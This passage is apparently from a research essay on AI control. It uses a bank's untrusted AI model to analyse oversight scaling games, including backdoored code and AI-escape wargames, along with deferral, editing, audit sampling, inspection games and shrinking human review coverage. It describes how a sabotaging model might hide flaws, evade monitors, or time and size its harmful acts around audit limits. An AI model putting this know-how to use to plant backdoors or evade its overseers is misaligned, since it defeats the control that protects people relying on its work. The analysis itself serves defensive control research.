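- *Debate.* Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which is right. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not. This held on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither side improved much.
- *Mafia.* In this party game, five villagers try to work out which of the players is secretly working against them. The villagers are the overseers. Both sides improved with capability, and the villagers improved faster.
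- *Backdoor Code.* The overseen model adds a hidden flaw to a program. It wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong result on an input the model has chosen, and gets past the overseer's review. More capable models did better in both roles, but the overseen models gained much more, while the overseers hardly improved.
- *Wargames.* One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides who won. More capable monitors did better, while more capable escapers did about the same.

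Backdoor Code is the closest to the bank's problem, and its slopes are the most worrying. But the overseen models improved because more capable ones were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer, and even the strongest models won barely half their games against the weakest overseers. If further gains came only from producing working flaws more often, the steep slope would flatten once models could nearly always produce one. This experiment can't show whether still stronger models would then get better at hiding flaws, which matters more for control.

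### Passing trust up a chain

The researchers also asked whether several small steps could replace one large one. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. The keep-pace view depends on this succession. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for the steps.

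More steps make each one easier but also add another chance to fail. When both slopes are 1, the result depends on the total gap and on the overseer's *head start*, meaning how many rating points it is ahead when the two models are equally capable. For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives:

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
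| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Splitting the gap between the overseer and the target model into a chain of smaller steps makes oversight worse if the overseer has no head start, and helps only a little with a large head start and a gap of this size. The researchers show that the benefit grows with the gap, so chains help most when the target model is far ahead and the task favours the overseer.

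For the four real games, they used the slopes and starting levels that they had measured and chose the best number of steps in each case. The chance of success across a 400-point gap was:

| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | positive | about zero | 51.7% |
| Mafia | steeper | positive | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | slight | steep | 10.0% |
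| Wargames | positive | about zero | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games, but its judge chooses between two answers and could get about 50% right by guessing. Guessing hardly ever wins the others. Wargames has favourable slopes but the lowest success rate, so a good trend doesn't make up for a poor starting position within this range.

Even a good chain becomes more likely to fail as developers extend it. The researchers point out that if each round of oversight has the same probability of failing, and any failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control halves at regular intervals. It halves after about 11 rounds at 94% success per round, the best figure in the example above, and after almost 700 rounds at 99.9%.

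### How far to trust the ratings

A 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers tested. Their weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1103, and their strongest, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, had 1377, a difference of 274 points. The success rates therefore depend on the straight lines continuing beyond the measured range without reaching a plateau. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, so every model in them is far weaker than today's.

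The researchers list further limits. They told the models to behave badly instead of training them to, and a Chatbot Arena rating is an imperfect measure of capability. The flaws in Backdoor Code were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, and playing an escaping AI in a story is different from actually escaping. Two advanced debaters might cooperate against the judge. In a real chain, one mistake could also make the next more or less likely. The researchers recommend repeating the work in more realistic settings, including AI control.

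The ratings also don't measure false alarms. The result in Backdoor Code depends only on whether the overseer catches a flawed program, so an overseer that flagged everything would never lose. To use these ratings for the bank, a test team would have to add harmless programs and compare overseers at the same false alarm rate.

Later work makes the debate result look less promising, although it doesn't test the rating model itself. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that many encouraging results for debate come from tests in which the judge lacks a document that the debaters can read, which is different from lacking ability. With judges weaker than the debaters, standard debate gave 49.2% accuracy on difficult expert questions. Letting the two models work together to find the exact point of disagreement, and change their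 minds if persuaded, raised accuracy to 62.1%. But this method assumes that both models are honest, so a control team couldn't rely on it for an untrusted worker.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, give a reason to expect the overseer's advantage to shrink. They re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The people probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't and could defer to it on everything else. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. In the new experiments, the simple oversight methods they tried brought no overall improvement. In one experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong.

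The exact percentages are therefore poor predictions for current models. Comparing slopes is more useful, because a defender can do it for any task where the same models can play both roles.

### When a constant gap is not enough

Suppose the gap in general capability between an overseer and the model it oversees stays fixed, and the overseer currently wins half the time. Suppose also that each point of general capability adds 1.0 point to the overseer's game rating and 1.2 points to the other model's. After both gain 500 points of capability, the overseer's rating is 100 points behind, and its chance of winning has fallen from 50% to 36%. After gains of 1,000 points, that chance is 24%, and after 2,000 it is 9%.

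Each point that the trusted model gains raises the ceiling, the strongest model the defender can safely oversee, by only 1.0/1.2, or about 0.83, points. A stricter safety standard lowers the ceiling but, if the lines are straight, doesn't change how much each point raises it.

In the bank example, the untrusted model is 6 points below the ceiling and gains 15 points a year. The table gives the time left before it reaches the ceiling, for two growth rates of the trusted model.

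| Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Trusted model gains 12 points a year | Trusted model gains 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 years | no crossing date |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 10 years | no crossing date |

With unfavourable slopes, even a trusted model that improves as fast as the untrusted one keeps control working for less than two and a half years. To keep the 6-point margin, the trusted model would have to gain 18 points a year, and at that rate it would catch up with the model it checks after two years and eight months. A defender who trusts checkers because they are weak can't let them improve that much.

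Favourable slopes can make up for a trusted model falling behind, so defenders should look for kinds of checking that have them. The MIT researchers recommend tasks that give the overseer both a head start and a steeper slope. The bank's test team can estimate the slopes by having each of its last few monitors check hostile versions of each of its last few workers. If new workers gain more against the old monitors than new monitors gain against the old workers, the bank can't rely on a constant gap in capability, and each new monitor will have to be closer to its worker than the last one was.

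## What handing over or rewriting risky steps costs

When the bank's monitor can't classify a change to the payment software as safe or unsafe, the bank can hand the step to its trusted model or have that model edit the change. Either way, a weaker model's work replaces some of the stronger model's, so the bank gains safety but more repairs fail.

### When to hand over a decision

Chow (1970) studied the trade-off for a classifier that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c sure of being right. If c is 0.1, for example, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. In *selective classification*, a related approach, the designer limits how often the classifier may decline instead of penalizing it for declining, which is closer to working with a fixed audit budget.

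Neither approach accounts for who decides the case afterwards. In *learning to defer* (Madras and colleagues, 2018), the case goes to an expert who also makes mistakes. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that when all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

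On that rule the bank would hardly ever defer, because its "expert" is the weaker model. Its reason for deferring is possible harm, which needs a separate term. Let u and t be the probabilities that the untrusted and the trusted model fail at a step, and L the cost of a failure. Let h be the probability that the untrusted model's output is harmful, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of handing over. If the trusted model does no deliberate harm, the bank should defer when:

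h × H > (t − u) × L + c

Suppose the untrusted model fails at 0.5% of steps and the trusted one at 3%. A failure costs $1,000, a harmful change costs $1 million, and handing over a step costs $5. Handing over a step is then worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 3 in 100,000. If the trusted model failed at 6% of steps, that threshold would rise to 6 in 100,000. A wider gap between the two failure rates therefore means the bank accepts more risk before it hands over a step.

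Both thresholds are very low. In the earlier resampling example, about 0.1% of the changes that passed the checker were harmful, which is more than thirty times the lower threshold. With those figures, the bank would do better to defer every step, and it would have no use for the stronger model. To defer only some steps, it needs a monitor good enough to show that most steps have far less than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

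The chance of harm is also the hardest number to estimate. In ordinary classification, developers can learn how far to trust a model's confidence by comparing its predictions with the right answers. This may not work for an untrusted model that hides a flaw on purpose, because the model could still be fully confident that its program works.

Mozannar and Sontag also show why a model should adapt to its expert. A simple model trained to handle every case may do badly on all of them, so it should focus on the cases the expert gets wrong. The bank can apply this idea in reverse by training its trusted model mainly on the kinds of steps it will have to take over.

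### Choosing between a weak and a strong model

Companies already divide work between weaker and stronger language models, mostly to save money. A *router* reads each request and decides which model should answer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that RouteLLM, a system from 2024, reduced costs about 3.7-fold on a chat benchmark but only 1.4- to 1.5-fold on school mathematics and general knowledge. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), one router got 96.4% of answers right, compared with 97.3% for always using the strong model, and cut the cost by 20% at hypothetical prices.

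These routers are designed to send the weaker model requests it can handle, while a control system sends it the risky ones. If the risky steps are also hard, each one the bank hands over will lower performance more than the routers' loss of less than a point suggests. RouteLLM's routers worked on new pairs of models without retraining, but less well when the new pair's quality gaps followed a different pattern from the old pair's. The bank would therefore have to test its deferral rule again after upgrading either model.

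*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use disagreement between models to decide when a small model needs help from a stronger one, even when nobody has marked the answers. The method can beat routers that learned from marked answers, and it becomes more accurate as the strong model's answers come closer to the truth.

The bank could try something similar by having both models do every step and keeping the trusted model's version whenever they disagree. If the untrusted model fails on 0.5% of steps and the trusted model on 3%, and their honest mistakes are independent, the trusted model is the one that fails in 86% of the cases where only one does. The bank would end up with a 97% success rate per step, the same as if it had deferred every step to the trusted model. The method also assumes that the untrusted model's answer is close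 to the truth, which the bank can't assume on a step where that model may be cheating.

### A task of fifty steps

Small differences per step add up over a long task. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. The untrusted model succeeds at each step with probability s and the trusted one with probability t. If the bank defers k steps and failures are independent:

chance of finishing the task = s^(50 − k) × t^k

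With s = 99.5% and t = 97%, the untrusted model finishes 78% of tasks on its own. This falls to 69% if the bank defers 5 steps in each task, and to 41% if it defers 25. Each deferral multiplies the chance of finishing a task by 0.97/0.995, a relative loss of about 2.5%.

| Untrusted model, success per step | Trusted model, success per step | No steps deferred | 5 deferred | 25 deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
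| 99.5% | 97% | 78% | 69% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 95% | 82% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 78% | 76% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 91% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 93% | 86% |

In the second row, only the untrusted model improves. Five deferred steps now lower the success rate by 13 percentage points instead of 9. A bank that defers 25 steps gains little from its new model, because the trusted model's mistakes now cause nearly all the failures. Its success rate rises only from 41% to 46%, compared with a rise from 78% to 95% without deferral.

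A better trusted model removes much of that loss. Raising its success rate per step from 97% to 99% raises success with 25 deferred steps from 41% to 69%. In the last row, the previous untrusted model has become the trusted one, and deferring even 25 steps lowers success by only 9 points. How often a developer can make that switch depends on how quickly trusted models improve.

The example assumes that every failure is final, which is harsh. If the trusted model noticed half of its failed steps and had one more try at each, the 41% in the first row would become 60%. A bank that can test a step right away and undo it can therefore reasonably defer more steps than one that discovers failures at the end of the month.

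### The cost of a strict filter

Iyengar measured how strict filtering affects an agent's success rate on real software problems. The agent wrote patches for 492 issues, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was right. With one attempt per issue and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. When the system rejected every patch that scored below 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, so the filter threw out almost a quarter of the working patches.

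That result includes the working repairs lost to filtering, but the resolve rate doesn't count the broken patches that the filter stopped. A bank might accept losing a quarter of its repairs to keep sabotage out of its payment system. The loss was this large partly because nothing replaced the rejected patches. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small labeled sample to set how strict the filter should be, chose no filter with one attempt per issue, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

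With deferral, a trusted model can write the replacement instead. If it could resolve 60% of the issues where the filter had rejected a working patch, the rate would recover to at least 29.5%. A weaker trusted model would recover less of the loss.

### Whether a weaker model can repair stronger work

Editing seems to require less of the trusted model than deferral does, because the trusted model starts from the stronger model's work and changes only what is wrong. Early research on correction had mixed results. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) recounts that Welleck and colleagues trained a separate corrector that also worked on the output of larger models. But Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their own reasoning without outside feedback.

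Newer models are better at correcting their own answers, especially when they can check the result. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their own answers. One task was to choose true and false values that make a long logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Reviewing removed 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so revision made it slightly less accurate.

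In AI control, editing is harder because the editor is weaker than the author. Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested this in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, using 48 pairs of open models on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. One model answered a question, and the other kept the answer if it seemed right and otherwise corrected it. When the weaker model reviewed, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average, falling significantly in 22 of the 48 pairs and rising significantly in only 8.

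The damage was more common when the gap in accuracy was wider. The weaker reviewer made the result significantly worse in 10 of the 13 pairs whose accuracy differed by at least 14 points, and in 12 of the other 35. The widely separated pairs had more questions that only the stronger model could answer, so the weaker reviewer had more good answers to break, though it did not break a larger share of them.

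Zhang and Shrestha used models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, well below the frontier, but *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry with much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed programs for 116 competition problems, and the reviewer could not run any code. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems. After GPT-5.5 reviewed and rewrote Claude's programs, only 82.8% worked, because the review fixed 3 programs and broke 13. It also raised the cost per problem from 23 to 38 cents. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, still slightly below Claude's result alone.

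In the 50-step example, suppose that editing fixes nothing and breaks one good step in a hundred. Editing five steps would lower the untrusted model's success rate from 78% to 74%, still above the 69% with deferral. Editing all 50 would lower it to 47%. These figures don't measure safety, so the bank would still need to check whether the edits had made the work safer.

The way reviewers fail is more worrying than the average loss. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, reviewers tended to follow the answer they were given, even when they would have done better alone. One problem required counting the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list at 29 and got 10 instead of 11. Qwen3-8B, the stronger of the two models, got 11 by itself. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it wrote down the correct limit but copied the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

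This happened often. On questions that only the weaker model could answer alone, its review produced the right answer 17% of the time. If sabotage works the same way, a trusted model editing the payment software may leave in a flaw that it would never have written itself. These mistakes were unintentional, though, and a reviewer told to look for sabotage might follow the author less often.

Starting from the specification avoids this problem, but then the trusted model is doing the step itself, and the bank loses as much as it would by deferring. Editing is a middle option between accepting the stronger model's work and deferring the step. Heavier editing removes more of the flaws that a light edit would miss, but also more of what the stronger model's skill added.

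Zhang and Shrestha had two models answer independently and trained a small program to choose between the answers, using signals such as each model's confidence. This was 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review the stronger one, and cost 18% less. For control, the trusted model's version would at least be free of the other model's influence. But Zhang and Shrestha trained the program on questions with known answers, and the bank has few examples of real sabotage to train it on.

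A weak reviewer can also point out problems and leave the repair to the stronger model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model's criticism is meant to help a strong model use its existing knowledge better, without giving it the solution. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that a specially trained critic with 14 billion parameters improved a stronger reasoning model by 1.5% over a majority vote among 32 answers. This kind of criticism works if the stronger model tries to answer correctly. An untrusted model might fix the fault the critic found and keep another, so the bank would have to check the new version from the beginning.

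Finding a mistake and repairing it are also different skills. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave several reviewers the same 100 olympiad solutions and let the original model revise whatever they rejected. A medium-sized model from another company raised accuracy from 52% to 64% without making any correct answer wrong, though it noticed only 56% of the wrong answers. The original model, reviewing itself, noticed 85% but also rejected 35% of its own correct answers, and its gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers while doubling the number of tokens used. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that reviewers below some level of ability use more tokens without improving the answers.

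Mistakes may also become harder to repair as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5, which solved 66% of a set of math problems, corrected 27% of its own errors, while a DeepSeek model that solved 94% corrected 17%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Both models are now old, and the stronger one made few errors to compare.

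A trusted model doesn't always have to understand a change to make it safer. It can delete a line that sends money to an unknown account without knowing how the rest of the program works, but it can't tell whether the program needed that line. The bank then has a safe program that may no longer process payments, which amounts to a false alarm that also creates extra work. Weaker models are most useful as editors when the bank can specify exactly what counts as an acceptable result and test for it afterwards.

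### If only a few steps are risky

An optimist could reply that most steps can't do much harm, so the bank needs to hand over very few. If one step in 50 is risky, handing it over lowers the chance of finishing the task only from 78% to 76%, a drop few banks would object to.

The reply assumes that the bank can tell which step is risky. Suppose a filter catches the risky step 99% of the time and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The bank then defers about six steps per task and finishes 67% of its tasks. False alarms account for nearly all the additional unfinished tasks, so the share of steps that the filter flags matters more than the share that are actually risky.

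AI companies already hand over requests in this way, but to prevent misuse by customers rather than sabotage by the model. Anthropic passes some requests for its Claude Fable 5 model to weaker Opus models. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the checks as "deliberately conservative". According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that look like risky security work may similarly go to the older GPT-5.2, and OpenAI expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

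On average, few sessions appear to fall back to a weaker model. Tech Jack Solutions reports an early figure of fewer than 5%, for which Anthropic is the only source. But some users are affected much more than others. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in offensive cybersecurity and doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. If 5% of customers did security work and lost the stronger model in 60% of their sessions, while everyone else lost it in 1%, the average would still be only about 4%. A bank whose agents mostly handle payments would, like the security customers, lose the stronger model far more often than average.

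Deferral also makes the stronger model harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A defender has to switch off the untrusted model's deferral to measure the capability gap.

The optimistic reply is weaker if the monitor flags whatever it doesn't understand. If the same model also takes over the flagged steps, it will get the steps it is worst at. In the first row of the 50-step table, suppose the trusted model has only an 80% chance of success on each of the five steps that the bank defers. It could still average 97% over all 50 steps if it would have a 98.9% chance on each of the other 45. The chance of finishing the task would then be 26% instead of 69%.

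The reply works best when a step is risky because of the kind of action it involves, and a weaker model can perform that action well. Sending a payment and changing someone's access rights are examples. A simple rule can identify such steps without judging the code, and the trusted model can carry them out from clear instructions. Such a rule wouldn't catch a hidden flaw in the interest calculation, so the bank would defer that step to the trusted model only if its monitor had already flagged it as suspicious.

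## How far human audit can grow

When neither the monitor nor the trusted model can settle whether a change to the payment software is safe, the bank can send the change to an expert. The expert can ask the payments team why it wanted the change, and may notice a kind of harm that no monitor has been trained to detect. But the bank can't copy an expert the way it copies a model. Automated checks may get cheaper every year, while the audit budget grows only as fast as the bank can hire experts and help each one review more changes.

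### Fifty cases a week

Even at a leading AI company, people review few cases. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes a passage from it in which researchers "manually review on the order of 50 trajectories per week", and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the same figure. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did on a task, and automated filters choose which ones people read.

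Anthropic may be able to manage more than fifty, since fifty at an hour each would be little more than one person's full-time job. But a team several times larger would still read only a tiny share of what the agents do, and most of what it read would probably be harmless.

Suppose the bank's agents produce a million transcripts a week, of which 10 are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,009 transcripts, and only 9 of those are bad. If the auditors read 50 flagged transcripts, picked at random, they find 0.45 bad ones on average (50 × 9/1,009). In 63% of weeks they find none.

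| Invented case | Transcripts flagged | Reviews | Bad transcripts found | Share of all bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,009 | 50 | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| Twice as many reviews | 1,009 | 100 | 0.9 | 8.9% |
| Monitor catches 99% of bad transcripts | 1,010 | 50 | 0.5 | 4.9% |
| False alarms cut tenfold | 109 | 50 | 4.1 | 41% |
| False alarms cut tenfold, twice as many reviews | 109 | 100 | 8.3 | 83% |
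| Ten times as much work | 10,090 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.45% |

Doubling the number of reviews only doubles the number of bad transcripts auditors find, to 0.9 a week. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises that number to 4.1, because auditors spend far less time on harmless transcripts. A monitor that catches 99% of bad transcripts instead of 90% hardly helps, because auditors still read only one flagged transcript in twenty. The better monitor would help much more if they could read every flagged transcript.

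The bank could also cut false alarms by making the monitor more lenient. If false alarms fell tenfold, the auditors would find slightly more bad transcripts than they did at the start, even if the monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 10%. But nine in ten bad transcripts would then never enter the queue, and hiring more auditors would not help find them. If the monitor's scores are any good, it is better to keep the queue long and read the transcripts with the highest scores first.

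Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 80% of the bad transcripts they read and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones as bad. In the starting case, they would confirm 0.36 bad transcripts and about one harmless one a week, so almost three out of four confirmed cases would be wrong. This is easy to fix by having a second auditor recheck only the confirmed cases, since there are just one or two a week. Any further time is better spent reading 50 new transcripts than rereading all of the first 50. If the two auditors' misses were independent, rereading would raise the true finds from 0.36 to 0.43 a week, while reading new transcripts would raise them to 0.71.

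The first find may matter more than the total number. All copies of a model run on the same parameters, so one confirmed act of sabotage is a reason to stop every copy, whereas catching a dishonest clerk tells a bank about only that clerk. In the starting case, auditors who recognise every bad transcript they read have a 37% chance of finding at least one in a week and a 99% chance over ten weeks. The model will have produced about 100 bad transcripts in those ten weeks, so whether the audit is good enough depends on whether the bank can survive that many.

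### When random checks work

Auditors who read only flagged transcripts never see what the monitor misses. They have to inspect some of the work at random to find it.

Let q be the share of an agent's actions that they inspect, and d the probability that an inspection reveals a harmful action as harmful. They catch any one harmful act with probability qd. If the agent commits k such acts and the inspections are independent:

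chance that all k acts escape = (1 − qd)^k

If the bank inspects 1.25% of actions and its auditors recognise harm 80% of the time, the chance of catching any given harmful act, qd, is 1%. The chance of catching at least one is 63% over 100 harmful acts and 95% over 300. An agent that keeps going gets away with an average of 99 harmful acts before the auditors catch one.

An audit of this kind, like OpenAI's random 5% sample, works better against repeated harm than against a single irreversible act. An agent that steals $1,000 at a time would take about $99,000 on average before the bank noticed. An agent that steals $1 million in one payment would go unnoticed 99 times out of 100, and even if the auditors picked that payment, the money might already be gone.

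This makes restrictions and audits more effective together than separately. If the agent's permissions allow no payment above $1,000, it needs a thousand payments to steal $1 million, and the chance that the audit misses all of them is about 0.004%. Some acts can't be split up or undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The bank would do better to inspect every such act beforehand, which raises the chance of catching a bad one from 1% to 80%. If only 40 of the million weekly transcripts contained such an act, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week could inspect them all.

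The same team could not run the random audit, because inspecting 1% of a million weekly transcripts means reading 10,000 a week. Fifty reviews cover 0.005%. At that rate, if there were 100 harmful acts, each in its own transcript, the auditors would have a 0.5% chance of finding at least one, even if they never made a mistake.

Real incidents can be as rare as the ones in the example. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three security incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. People reading 50 randomly chosen runs a week would need about eleven years for an even chance of coming across one of the three. Models should therefore do the reading when random samples are large.

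The formula also assumes the auditors' misses are independent. If the 80% means they always recognise four out of five kinds of harm and never the fifth, they will never catch an agent whose harmful acts are all of the fifth kind.

### When the other side responds to the audit

So far we have assumed that harmful acts occur at a fixed rate, whatever the auditors do. Inspection games drop that assumption. They are mathematical models in which one party must obey a rule but may gain by breaking it, and an inspector has limited means of checking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

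Inspection can be treated as an extension of hypothesis testing, the statistical method for deciding whether data contradict an assumption. A scientist testing a drug doesn't expect patients' blood pressure to depend on how strict the test is, but a tax inspector has to expect that people who cheat will choose their methods with the inspection in mind. The evidence on verifiers came from honest mistakes, so, like the drug test, it doesn't account for deliberate evasion.

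In Melvin Dresher's 1962 game, one of the early models of inspection, an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The other party sees each inspection and may break the rule once.

The smallest interesting case has two weeks and one inspection. The violator scores 1 for a violation that escapes, −1 for one that the inspector catches, and 0 for staying honest. If the inspector always inspects in the same week, the violator can safely violate in the other. The inspector does best by inspecting in the first week with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. A violation in the first week then escapes two times in three, for an average score of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting also scores 1/3 on average, because one time in three the inspection has already been used and the violator can safely violate in the second week. Otherwise the violator stays honest and scores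 0. With any other probability, either violating in the first week or waiting would score more than 1/3.

The bank's auditors would be in a similar position if they had used up their 50 reviews by Thursday and the agents could tell. They should randomly hold back some reviews for the end of the week and hide from the agents how many remain. Avenhaus and colleagues use sequential games like Dresher's to make the general point that an inspector with limited resources has to use them strategically.

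Catching violations is only part of the purpose. In Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, the ideal inspection scheme is one that induces legal behaviour, so that there is nothing to catch. Let G be what a violator gains by escaping and P the penalty if the inspector succeeds. Breaking the rule doesn't pay when:

qd × P > (1 − qd) × G

With qd at 1%, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain, so deterring someone who could steal $1,000 requires a penalty of more than $99,000. With qd at 10%, just over $9,000 is enough.

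An inspector can often do better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it, which the theory calls *leadership*. Without that commitment, some cheating continues, because if nobody cheated, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and cheating would become worthwhile again. Credibly promising a rate just high enough to satisfy the inequality removes the reason to cheat. The inspector announces only the rate and keeps the choice of cases secret.

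This deterrence works only if the inspected party cares about being caught. A government that violates an arms treaty risks sanctions, and a tax cheat risks a fine. Developers can shut down or retrain an AI system, but nobody knows whether a given untrusted model has aims that would make it avoid this, or whether it looks that far ahead. A model may also have no reason to believe the announced audit rate, since it can't check the auditors' records. And if a single act could put the model beyond any later correction, P would be close to zero for that act, and no later audit would deter it.

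An audit can detect harmful acts even if it doesn't deter them. The formula (1 − qd)^k holds whatever the agent's goals are, as long as the auditors choose at random and can recognise harmful acts when they see them. But a model that does respond to the audit might commit fewer, larger harmful acts instead of none, because the chance of being caught rises with the number of acts, not their size, which is another reason for the payment limit. For planning, it seems safer for the bank to count only what its audit would catch and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

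### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

In the example, the audit team stayed at 50 reviews a week, and the tenfold increase in work in the last row cut the share of bad transcripts found by a factor of ten. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly work can grow at a real company. It followed a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them.

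By April 2026, output per developer had doubled, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written with AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a review in which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

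The percentages show only part of the change, because for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 a year later. On these figures, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people carefully reviewed more pull requests than before. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The increase in careful reviewing came from additional reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers may read carefully before approving silently, so this doesn't prove that they stopped looking. But a bank should worry about this pattern if its audit plan assumes that busy experts will review twice as much.

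A rule like the one for monitoring compute gives the change in human coverage:

change in coverage = (growth in reviewers × growth in cases per reviewer) / growth in work

If each reviewer handles the same number of cases as before, coverage at this company falls to 1.5/3.1, or 48%, in about a year. Two more years at the same rates would cut it to 11%. No company is likely to keep up exactly these rates, but coverage halved in only about a year even though the company was adding reviewers.

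One objection is that nothing bad seems to have happened as a result. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. If the AI reviewers did the job as well as people, losing human review did the company no harm.

He and colleagues read their data more cautiously, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that has become harder to maintain, and the AI label may have been applied mostly to safer changes. The company is also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. Reversals are an even weaker measure for control, because somebody has to notice a flaw before anyone reverses the change that introduced it. A hidden flaw in the bank's interest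 calculation might not affect this statistic for years.

The AI-written changes didn't save people time either. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to adoption. These are only correlations, since an AI-written change may be more complex in ways its size doesn't show.

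### What AI assistance can add

The bank could give each auditor an AI assistant. In the million-transcript example, an assistant that halves the reading time raises the weekly finds from 0.45 to 0.9. One that correctly dismisses nine out of ten false alarms, without dismissing any bad transcripts, raises them to 4.1. It therefore makes sense to look for help with dismissing false alarms before help with reading faster. If the assistant dismisses a bad transcript, no auditor will see it, so the auditors should recheck a sample of its dismissals.

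Scientific journals and conferences also face a flood of AI-written work and have begun to test AI reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which 45 expert scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers of a paper made the same criticism of the same part only 3.4% of the time. The rate was 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer, and 20.9% for two AI reviewers.

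An AI reviewer therefore differed from a human reviewer nearly as much as another human would have, and the experts judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised to be correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that the human panel made, though it commented on 83% of the same parts of the papers. Extra AI reviewers repeat each other more than extra people do, as expected from models with correlated errors.

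These results favour adding one AI reviewer to a human audit team rather than replacing the team with three AI reviewers. They are only a rough guide to auditing, because two good reviewers may easily choose different criticisms from the dozens a paper can deserve, while two auditors may be looking for the same hidden payment. Nearly one in five of the points that only AI raised were wrong, and an audit team would have to spend time ruling out such points.

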